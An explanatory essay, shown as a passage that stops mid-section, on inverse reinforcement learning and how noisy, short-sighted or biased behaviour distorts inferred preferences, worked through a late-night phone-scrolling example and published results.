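# Who counts as the expert in inverse reinforcement learning when behaviour is noisy, constrained or maladaptive

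## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it watches?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a score for each outcome, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that earns the highest total. The score is easy to write for chess, where a win is worth one, a draw zero and a loss minus one. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for driving across a city or clearing a table, but plenty of people can do both. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of people doing the task and looks for a score that would explain their behaviour.

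Researchers call the person whose behaviour is recorded the expert, or the demonstrator. Inferring what someone wants from what they do requires an assumption about how wants produce actions. The classical assumption, reflected in the word "expert", is that the person acts optimally, choosing whichever available action best serves their wants. This is reasonable for a skilled driver on a familiar road, but much less obviously so for someone who is on their phone at one in the morning and will be annoyed about it at breakfast. How reliable the inference is when people make mistakes, have few options, or act in ways they regret depends on how the method uses this assumption, so an explanation of the method comes first.

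### The decision at eleven o'clock

A person who either scrolls on a phone or goes to sleep each night at eleven faces a problem usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this process roughly as follows. The states are the situations the person can be in, here rested or tired at eleven o'clock. The actions are scrolling and sleeping. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. Scrolling probably leads to a tired tomorrow, and sleeping to a rested one. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R assigns a number to each step and represents what the person wants. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward t nights away is multiplied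 by γᵗ.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The person's return is the discounted sum of rewards over all the nights to come, and Q(s, a) is the return they can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible ever after. Suppose scrolling is worth 1 more than sleep on the night itself, and always brings a tired day that costs 2 on the following one. Then

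Q(scroll) − Q(sleep) = 1 − 2γ.

With the same rewards, the difference is −0.8 when γ = 0.9, so the optimal policy is to sleep, and +0.2 when γ = 0.4, so the optimal policy is to scroll.

In the inverse problem, the analyst has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a record of nights, and looks for a reward function that would lead a person to behave that way. The analyst also has to supply the discount factor γ, which researchers tend to choose somewhat arbitrarily, as Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that, under any of the standard models, if γ is wrong, the learned reward is no longer guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one.

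### Three models of the person

What connects the unknown reward to the visible behaviour is a behavioural model. Skalse and Abate count three that underlie most of the algorithms.

The oldest is optimality. The person takes only actions of the highest value:

π(a | s) > 0 only if Q(s, a) is the maximum over all actions in s.

The second is Boltzmann rationality, which Ramachandran and Amir used in their 2007 paper *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Better actions are exponentially more likely, but no action is ever certain:

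π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss; as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one.

The third, maximum causal entropy, comes from the work of Brian Ziebart. Here the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability,

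expected sum of γᵗ (R + (1/β) H(π)),

where H is the entropy of the choice in each state, a measure that peaks when all actions are equally likely. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with Q replaced by a "soft" value:

Qsoft(s, a) = expected value of R(s, a, s′) + (γ/β) ln Σ exp(β Qsoft(s′, a′)).

The two models differ in how the person looks ahead. A Boltzmann-rational person values tonight's options as if they will choose perfectly every later night, even though the model assumes they won't. In the soft-value model, the person takes the randomness of their later choices into account when comparing tonight's options. The two models are the same for a single choice with no later consequences.

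Gleave and Toyer also derive the third model without invoking a preference for randomness. They describe each step by a few features, such as whether the person scrolled. Many policies would reproduce the average features in the record, so the derivation uses the most random one, which assumes the least beyond what the data show. The multipliers that enforce the match are the weights of a reward function.

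The noisy models are popular because real records contain stray actions. If a reward function ranks scrolling strictly above sleep, one early night refutes it under optimality, but is merely unlikely under the other two models. There is no agreement on how to explain that night. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the machine-learning literature and its counterpart in economics, point out that the same exponential formula has quite different interpretations. For Ramachandran and Amir, the early night is an error of optimisation. In the entropy models, it reflects a direct preference for mixing actions. Economists usually assume that the person chose the best action every time, but that the observer could not see everything that influenced the choice, such as an early train the next morning. If these unseen influences follow a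 Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the economists' choice probabilities match those of the entropy model.

### Ninety nights out of a hundred

Now suppose the record covers 100 nights, all starting from the same state, and the person scrolled on 90 of them.

If the analyst assumes that the person always acts optimally, both actions must be optimal because the person took both, and they must therefore have equal value. The analyst has to conclude that the person is indifferent between scrolling and sleep, and would conclude the same from a record of ten nights of scrolling and ninety of sleep.

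Under Boltzmann rationality the proportions matter. Dividing one choice probability by the other cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

π(scroll) / π(sleep) = exp(β (Q(scroll) − Q(sleep))),

so that

Q(scroll) − Q(sleep) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) / β.

With β = 1 this is ln 9, about 2.2. If tonight's choice does not affect tomorrow, the difference in value is also the difference in reward, so scrolling is worth 2.2 units more than sleep. Maximum causal entropy gives the same figure, since the most random policy that matches a 90 per cent rate puts a weight of 2.2 on scrolling. The optimality assumption implied indifference, which now looks implausible because a difference of 2.2 makes this record roughly 10¹⁶ times more probable than a difference of zero does.

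With a hundred nights of data, a conventional 95 per cent interval around the 2.2 runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. More nights would narrow that interval, but they would not help to choose β. The answer is 1.1 with β = 2 and 4.4 with β = 0.5, and the record of a single repeated choice contains nothing that favours one value over another. Rawat and Rust make the related observation that an analyst can always take the logarithm of the choice probabilities as the reward, and that this "trivial" reward fits the behaviour perfectly. Here it gives ln 0.9 for scrolling and ln 0.1 for sleep, which differ by exactly the same 2.2. The calculation therefore restates the diary in other units, and any claim that the number measures what the person wants comes from the behavioural model.

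The problem gets worse when the analyst includes the next day. Suppose the analyst already knows that a tired day means a loss of 2 for the person, and sets γ at 0.9. The record still implies a difference in value of 2.2, but this is now what remains after subtracting a discounted loss of 1.8, so the immediate reward of scrolling must exceed that of sleep by 4.0. The more harm scrolling does the next day, the more the analyst must conclude the person wanted it. That reasoning is sound if the person made a deliberate sacrifice, but close to backwards if scrolling is a bad habit.

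Even when the behavioural model is right, some ambiguity about the reward remains. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged (in the noisy models an unknown β absorbs the change), and adding a constant to every reward benefits all policies equally. Potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. If Φ is 5 for rested and 0 for tired, the person collects a bonus on becoming rested and gives it back on leaving that state. Over any sequence of nights the additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determine the reward up to potential shaping and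 redistribution of reward among the possible next states that keeps its average the same. Skalse and Abate show that these changes, together with positive rescaling, are exactly the ones that preserve the ranking of all policies in a given environment. The ambiguity is therefore mostly harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can cause errors when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward, learned in city traffic, fits the city data and fails in the country.

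What should worry the analyst more is that one record admits at least three readings which disagree about the person:

- The person prefers scrolling. They like it more than an early night, they accept the tiredness, and the 2.2 is a fair measure of a real want.
- The person lapses. A lapse is an action that someone planned against beforehand or rejects on reflection. They meant to be asleep by half past eleven on all hundred nights and managed it on ten.
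- The person lacks a good alternative. The option set, meaning the actions they could take and knew of at the time, did not really contain sleep, because of insomnia or a neighbour's music. Their choice was between scrolling and lying awake, and the 2.2 compares those two.

All three produce the same ninety-ten split. Boltzmann noise allows for occasional mistakes, but it makes the worse action the less frequent one, so it can't represent a person who makes the mistake on most nights. No number of such records can by itself show whether the person wanted to act that way or did so by mistake.

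### Where the assumption comes from

Economists had been making the same inference for decades. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on purchases rather than on satisfactions that cannot be observed. A consumer who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another has revealed a preference for the first. The purchase is no evidence of whether they prefer it to bundles they could not afford. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases meets a certain consistency condition, some well-behaved utility function always fits it. Economists can test for this consistency, but it does not show that people buy what is good for them, or what they would choose on reflection, and the theorem does not assume that they do.

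This tradition treated each purchase as a single choice. Rawat and Rust trace the extension to sequences of choices from Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of choice with random influences to John Rust's 1987 work, which applied that model to decisions with later consequences. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control engineering in 1964, when he asked which objectives would make a given control rule optimal.

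Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 1998 with *Learning agents for uncertain environments*, which cites a paper by Rust called *Do people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality?* Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) more or less settled that question by definition. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Their main technical worry was that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so optimality alone is not enough to choose between them. They therefore preferred reward functions that set the observed policy as far as possible above its rivals. This is a sensible way to break ties, but it also assumes more about the expert. Rawat and Rust relay Ziebart's complaint that such methods require the demonstration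 to beat every alternative by a margin, when real demonstrations are noisy and the chosen features always miss something the person cared about. The probabilistic models grew out of that complaint.

### Copying a skill and learning a want

Ng and Russell had two purposes, to let a machine acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. Ramachandran and Amir likewise distinguished apprenticeship learning from preference elicitation. This distinction greatly affects what "expert" means.

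For copying behaviour, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function and still produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy that accumulates the same discounted feature totals as the expert earns the same return, whatever the weights are. Assuming expertise also carries little risk here, because the designer picks skilled demonstrators and can check the result from outside, for example by seeing whether a car stayed in its lane. If the demonstrator was mediocre, the copy is mediocre too, but the cause is usually clear.

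A faithful copy of the person in the bedtime record scrolls on ninety nights in a hundred, so it does about as well as the person did under any of the three readings.

Learning what the person wants is different because somebody will act on the answer. Suppose a developer gives the learned reward to an assistant that arranges the person's evenings. The assistant computes the policy with the highest return. Because the reward favours scrolling by 2.2 units, that policy is to scroll every night, which discards the ten nights of sleep as noise. If the person simply prefers scrolling, they lose little. If they were lapsing, they lose the only nights that went to plan. Under the third reading, the assistant makes permanent a choice that better earplugs might have changed.

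The analyst also cannot fix this by finding a better demonstrator, because the aim of preference elicitation is to learn what this particular person wants, and nobody has tested how good they are at getting it. The meaning of "expert" has shifted from someone who is good at a task to someone whose conduct is the authority on their own good. Skalse and Abate, who write mainly with this second use in mind, think a completely accurate model of human behaviour will never be realistic, except perhaps in narrow domains.

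### A case where the assumption serves well

Route choice is one such narrow domain. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a route-preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. They know of no larger published real-world application of the method.

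*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), the original paper, shows what those figures measure. The states are about 200 million road segments, and the actions are turns. Every segment has a negative reward, and the destination has a reward of zero. The team counted a recommendation as correct only if it matched the traveller's whole route. Compared with a baseline of predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, the learned rewards raised the share of correct routes, in relative terms, by 15.9 per cent for cars and 24.1 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For cars worldwide, the share rose from about 43 per cent to just under 50.

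The paper also contains a rare direct comparison of the behavioural models. In nine metropolitan areas, with the same form of reward function throughout, a method that assumes the driver follows the single best path matched 46.8 per cent of car trips. The Boltzmann version matched 49.9 per cent and maximum entropy 50.1 per cent. Allowing for noise raised the match rate by about three points, and the kind of noise hardly mattered. A hybrid that treats drivers as weighing all paths for the next ten steps and following the best path after that did slightly better, at 50.3 per cent. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the hybrid may be closer to how people plan.

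The assumption holds up here because the analyst knows where the traveller was going, which is most of what the traveller wanted, and the alternatives are on the map. Drivers also often know better than the people who built the system. In Nottingham, the map data marked one stretch of road as private because of a gate, so the old routing sent cars on a long, narrow detour. The gate is never closed, and the drivers, who rightly count as experts here, went through it. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error.

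Even so, the score measures agreement with what travellers did. If they shared a bad habit, a model that reproduced it would score well, so the gains are better evidence that the model copies behaviour than that it captures what travellers want. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, and some of them were presumably just following its directions. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but they concede that their policy will still pick up some rewards that do not reflect users' true preferences. Removing loops is easy to defend on the road, because almost all drivers who make them are trying to get somewhere else. To clean the bedtime record in the same way, an analyst would first have to decide whether to treat the ten nights or the ninety as noise.

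## What happens when the person errs at random, or errs in a regular way?

An analyst can allow for a person's mistakes if they are random in the way Boltzmann rationality assumes. Someone who values sleep one unit more than scrolling will, at β = 1, scroll on about 27 nights in a hundred, and an analyst who assumes the same β can recover that one-unit difference from how often they scroll. But if the person scrolls by mistake on most nights, the analyst will wrongly infer that they value scrolling more than sleep, because the model assumes that people choose the better option more often.

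### What β can absorb

On the bedtime record, changing β rescales the inferred preference for scrolling (1.1 at β = 2, 4.4 at β = 0.5), but no positive β turns it into a preference for sleep. A low β, which describes a careless person, makes the inferred preference for scrolling stronger, because a careless person who still scrolls on ninety nights would have to want to very much.

A wrong value for the rationality parameter β does little harm by itself. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour in maximum-entropy models depends on the reward only through its product with β, so a wrong value just rescales the learned reward.

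The scale of the learned reward matters once the analyst combines it with a number from another source. With the earlier discounted loss of 1.8 for a tired day, the immediate advantage of scrolling over sleep is 1.8 + 2.2/β, or 2.9 when β = 2 and 6.2 when β = 0.5. If a late film is equally tiring and has an immediate advantage of 4 over sleep, an assistant choosing between the two activities would pick the film when β = 2 and scrolling when β = 0.5.

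A regular error does more damage. Take the person from the first bedtime example, for whom scrolling is worth 1 more than sleep on the night itself. Sleep is better for them by 0.8 at γ = 0.9, which they would endorse at breakfast, but at eleven o'clock they act on γ = 0.4, which makes scrolling look better by 0.2. With a β of about 11 they scroll on ninety nights in a hundred. An analyst who knows their β and the cost of a tired day, but assumes γ = 0.9, looks for an immediate reward r such that r − 1.8 = 0.2. The answer is 2, twice the true figure, and the best policy under this reward is to scroll every night. The analyst was wrong only about how far ahead the person was looking, and the short-sightedness has turned into a fondness for the phone. (Present bias, where the discounting changes as the moment arrives, can have the same effect.)

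If the analyst assumes the wrong model of how the person behaves, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes this behavioural misspecification from statistical misspecification, where the analyst's family of functions is too limited to fit the data.

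### When a wrong model is harmless

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate. Call the analyst's behavioural model f, and the process that really produces the behaviour g. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward is R\*, the analyst observes the policy g(R\*) and, with unlimited data, settles on some reward R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R\*).

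The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f recovers a reward equivalent to R\* when f is correct, and that g never produces a policy that f could not produce.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence between rewards. The weaker standard requires two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. Their theorems give the following limits.

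| The analyst assumes | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any process that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions, and only those, the likeliest in each state | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Maximum causal entropy | A class with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy, and nothing else |

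The weaker standard is easier for the Boltzmann model to meet, because mistakes don't have to follow an exponential curve or become rarer as they become more serious. Someone who prefers sleep and manages it on 51 nights in a hundred satisfies the condition, even if the other 49 follow a strict pattern. The condition fails only when a mistake is the most common action in some state, which purely random mistakes never are. The person who meant to sleep on all hundred nights and managed ten fails the test. So does someone who sleeps on time six nights a week but lapses on most Sundays, if the analyst treats Sunday as a separate state, and the learned reward will then favour scrolling on Sundays.

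The two noisy models are not interchangeable either. A person who maximises causal entropy values having options, so a situation with n equally good actions is worth an extra (ln n)/β to them. That bonus can regularly lead them to choose an action that does not maximise reward, and an analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality then has no guarantee of finding even the optimal policy. The choice between the two models hardly mattered in the Google Maps comparison. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns whether an error is possible for some reward function, because the comparison tested only one.

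Skalse and Abate also prove that wrong transition probabilities, like a wrong discount factor, remove the guarantee for every standard model. An analyst who used the true probabilities would be using the wrong ones for someone who falsely believes that half an hour on the phone helps them fall asleep. The proof covers any behavioural model that predicts the same behaviour for rewards that differ only by potential shaping (for the discount factor) or by redistribution among next states (for the transitions). A more realistic model of the person would probably have the same weakness, because these changes to the reward don't affect which policies are better.

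The discount factor is irrelevant, however, if actions have no influence on what happens next, or if the analyst knows in advance that only one transition carries any reward. The guarantee also either holds completely or fails. Skalse and Abate presume that a γ close to the true one would give similar optimal policies, but they leave this unproved because their 2023 framework has no measure of similarity.

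### How large the error can be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one about this. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an action's true probability to its assumed probability.

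The discouraging theorem applies to any problem with continuous actions, such as steering. For any dataset and any tolerance, however small, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who stays within that tolerance of the assumed model in every state, and for whom each recorded action is the most probable one. The squared error in the inferred reward still exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. They alter the demonstrator's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. A sufficiently thin spike in a continuous distribution contains almost no probability, so the divergence from the assumed model barely changes, but the analyst sees only the actions at the spikes. Hong and colleagues consider this adversarial construction unlikely to arise in practice. The demonstrator would have to be very likely to turn the wheel by precisely the recorded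 angle and very unlikely to turn it slightly more.

The encouraging theorem excludes such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for one thing rises, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under that condition, with c measuring how strongly it holds,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the two policies.

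Improving the model then lowers the upper limit on the error. In gridworlds (small maps of square cells) and the game Lunar Lander, the team found that small divergences did not lead to large reward errors, either with simulated biases or with one derived from human play.

The protection this gives depends on c, which can be very small for strong habits. In a Boltzmann choice between two actions with β = 1, c can be no larger than p(1 − p), where p is the most extreme choice probability that the candidate rewards allow. If they allow a 90 per cent habit, 2/c is at least 22, and if they allow a 99 per cent habit, it is at least about 200. The model's error is also large for the person who lapses. If sleep is really better by 0.8, the Boltzmann model at β = 1 predicts scrolling on 31 nights in a hundred, but the person in the record scrolls on 90.

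Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were much more pessimistic, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds, and that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. Multiplying a reward by a thousand puts it far from the original without changing any decision, while two rewards can be very close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Their own measure, a STARC metric, removes the differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the distance between them. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 only when the rankings agree.

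Part of the disagreement comes from these measures of error. Suppose a correct model of someone would predict scrolling on 49 nights in a hundred, and a small unmodelled habit raises this to 51. The divergence is 0.0008. At β = 1, the inferred difference in reward is +0.04 instead of −0.04, a squared error of 0.0064. The same mistake scores 1 on the STARC metric, the worst possible score, because the ranking has flipped. An assistant using this reward would choose the wrong activity every night, but the person would lose little because they are so close to indifferent. The small divergence and squared error don't show that the preference is reversed, and the STARC score overstates the stakes. For preference elicitation, the direction of the preference seems to matter more than the stakes, since the true stakes are unknown whenever β is.

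### Irrational people can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested whether irrationality always makes rewards harder to infer. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They started with the Bellman update, which values a situation as the best action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and altered one component at a time. Replacing the maximum over actions with a softer choice gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the transition probabilities gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and shortening the horizon gives myopia. Other changes produced loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting and a fixation on the most intense moment of an experience.

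The main test used 64 possible reward functions and 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. The simulated person took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the algorithm, which was given that person's exact bias, calculated the probability of each reward function from those steps. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the algorithm identified the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Moderate optimism helped most, followed by the illusion of control and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. These results use the best of a range of settings for each bias, and many other settings made inference worse.

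In the bedtime example, a perfectly rational person scrolls every night whether scrolling is better by 0.5 or by 5, so an observer cannot tell from the record whether the preference is mild or strong. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 scrolls on about 62% of nights in the first case and 99% in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-action problems, the Boltzmann policy identifies the reward completely while the rational policy reveals nothing about it.

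They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge and the driver had one of four reward functions. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, all four reward functions led to much the same manoeuvre, a merge between two other cars. The algorithm's average log loss, which is lower when it gives the true reward a higher probability, was 1.383, almost exactly what guessing among the four would give. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the log loss fell to 0.690. A second method, which estimates a single best reward, recovered weights with a cosine similarity to the true ones of 0.999 from the short-sighted driver and 0.350 from the far-sighted one. The practical gap was smaller, as driving by the recovered weights earned 94 per cent of the achievable return for the short-sighted driver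 and 86 per cent for the far-sighted one.

All this requires the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues modelled the biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the algorithm often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. One gridworld contains a modest reward nearby and a possibly larger one further off. Someone who plans up to four steps ahead heads for the near reward because the other is more than four steps away. The algorithm treats this as a choice between the two, so it assigns increasing probability to the far reward not being worth much more.

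However, an approximate model of the bias was often enough. Knowing the type of irrationality but not its degree gave better results in many cases than assuming Boltzmann noise, and so did confusing two kinds of myopia, a short horizon and a steep discount. An analyst who knew that our scroller was short-sighted could therefore use a rough guess at how short-sighted. Chan and colleagues told the algorithm which bias to expect, so their results don't show whether an analyst could identify the bias from behaviour.

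### Choosing β when nobody knows it

Most analysts have no detailed theory of the person's bias, only a single rationality parameter, β, which they often leave at 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, show that it is safer to set β too low than too high. If the person always picks the best option, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the data whatever β the analyst assumes. But each bad choice makes the true reward look exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises. For someone who prefers sleep by one unit, a single night of scrolling has a probability of 0.27 at β = 1 and about 0.00005 at β = 10. At β = 10, one lapse is nearly enough to persuade the analyst that this person doesn't prefer sleep.

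Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving people a known goal and recording how well they pursued it. They then used the fitted value when inferring an unknown goal. In simulated gridworlds, this helped with short-sighted people and with those who fixate on intense moments, but it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. It did not help with optimists. For one extremely short-sighted group, with a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but did not recover the reward, because many other rewards reproduced the behaviour equally well. A good fit to someone's behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the analyst understands what they want.

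The best kind of evidence also depends on β. A demonstration is a choice among all the courses of action open to the person, so when people choose well, it carries more information than a comparison between two. When they choose almost at random, most of their demonstrations reveal very little, and an algorithm learns more from a comparison between two informative alternatives. Ghosal and colleagues found this reversal even when people were equally rational in both tasks. In practice, one task is often harder. In one study, seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, while people answered the comparisons almost perfectly. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. The benefit was particularly large when the algorithm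 could select which of the two to request.

Seven people is a very small sample, but the more basic obstacle to using this method at bedtime is that researchers can't tell people what to want then. Ghosal and colleagues could measure rationality because they had assigned the participants' goals, and a β measured on a navigation puzzle may not carry over to bedtime. β may also change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling suboptimal people assumes that their policy is fixed, which is doubtful for anyone still learning how an app affects their mornings.

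More recent work supports the advice to err on the low side. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) developed a method that estimates a distribution over possible rewards and can learn from the raw pixels of video games, but still needs the designer to supply β. In a separate test, they simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and ran the algorithm 30 times on each demonstrator with each of the four β values. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the learned policy gave to the best action. With little data, the algorithm did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Slight underestimates also beat slight overestimates overall. For their main results, though, they gave the algorithm the same β that had generated the demonstrations, which no analyst of real behaviour would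 know. And because every demonstrator in the separate test was Boltzmann-rational, the test doesn't show how the algorithm handles regular errors.

### Drivers who do not notice the ice

Errors may be most likely to mislead an analyst when the person chose sensibly but had overlooked something. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. A driver first selects which objects to keep in mind, weighing the value of a better plan against a penalty for each object included. Habit also influences the selection, so someone used to a warm climate may tend to leave out ice. The driver then plans correctly for a road without the omitted objects.

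In a small simulated world, a driver earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Ice carried no penalty, but gave the car a 40 per cent chance of sliding sideways, possibly into something else. Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 journeys by a driver who tended to notice cones and overlook ice. This driver crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often.

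They then applied standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver saw everything. To make the task easier, they supplied the true rewards for the goal, the cones and the cars, and let the algorithm add one reward for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor, β and the rate of purely random moves. Because the method assumed that the driver had seen the ice, it had to explain the crossing with a reward for driving on ice between cones. The fitted driver still did not behave like the original driver. It was more erratic, sometimes missed the goal, and crossed the first patch while largely avoiding the second. A preference for driving on ice is odd enough to make an analyst suspicious, but a preference for scrolling past midnight would look plausible even if the person had merely lost track of the time.

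The opposite mismatch occurs when the person knows more than the analyst. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) study settings such as healthcare, where a doctor may act on information missing from the patient's record. A near-optimal decision then looks like an error, and the learned reward may be misleading. Their method searches for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If a small change is enough, missing information is a plausible explanation for what looked like the doctor's mistake.

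Banerjee and colleagues can also recover a driver's habits of attention from behaviour. They simulated 1,000 drivers, each making 125 journeys across 25 road layouts, and estimated the tendencies to overlook ice and cones quite accurately. They had less success with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one is so large that drivers attend to them whatever their habits. In ten real road scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company, about twelve minutes of simulated driving each was enough to estimate three other attentional biases. Both tests used only simulated drivers and gave the algorithm the true reward function. Standard inverse reinforcement learning takes the person's way of planning as given and infers what they want, and this method does the reverse. Banerjee and colleagues leave the case where both are unknown to future work.

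## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

If an analyst knows neither what a late-night scroller wants nor how that person chooses, no amount of behaviour is enough to work out both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this even for an analyst who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. They also argued that preferring simple explanations, the usual way to choose between theories that fit the same facts, does not help.

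The difficulty matters for an assistant that is supposed to improve on what people do, or, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano puts it, to find "a policy better than the one you are learning from".

### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function. The planner p is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour, biases and blind spots included, so formally it is a function that takes in a reward function and gives back a policy. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality both describe planners. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if

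p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Someone who scrolls on ninety nights in a hundred may therefore value scrolling above sleep, or sleep above scrolling, by any amount, if their planner produces the same behaviour whatever they value. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it establishes that behaviour by itself rules out no reward function.

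Watching the person in more settings does not help separate what they want from their mistakes, although it does help with milder ambiguities. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. But the proof assumes that the analyst knows how the person plans. Without that knowledge, a planner that ignores rewards and simply outputs the person's actions can also fit whatever they do in a new setting, such as a cabin with no signal.

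The same point in terms of probability is that the likelihood of a policy given a reward is a sum over planners,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

so an analyst with no view about which planners are likely cannot say how well any reward explains the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see here an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise.

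### Three people who spend the same nights

The planner that ignores everything is odd, but much more ordinary pairs of planner and reward also fit the bedtime record. Three different people could each have produced it.

| The person | How they choose | Reward of scrolling minus sleep | Chance of scrolling | Best policy under that reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes scrolling | Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | +2.2 | 90% | Scroll every night |
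| Dislikes scrolling and tends to do the opposite of what they want | Boltzmann formula with β = −1 | −2.2 | 90% | Sleep every night |
| Has no preference and follows a rule | Scrolls on nine nights in ten, whatever the reward | 0 | 90% | Either |

The two minus signs in the middle row cancel, since exp(−1 × −2.2) equals exp(1 × 2.2). Any particular sequence of ninety late nights and ten early ones has probability 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ under all three accounts, so a longer diary would never favour one over another. The earlier factor of 10¹⁶ in favour of a difference of 2.2 over indifference came entirely from holding the planner fixed.

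Armstrong and Mindermann construct the same trio for policies without randomness. Their greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and they pair it with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward and is paired with the negative of that function. The indifferent planner always returns the observed policy and is paired with a reward of zero everywhere.

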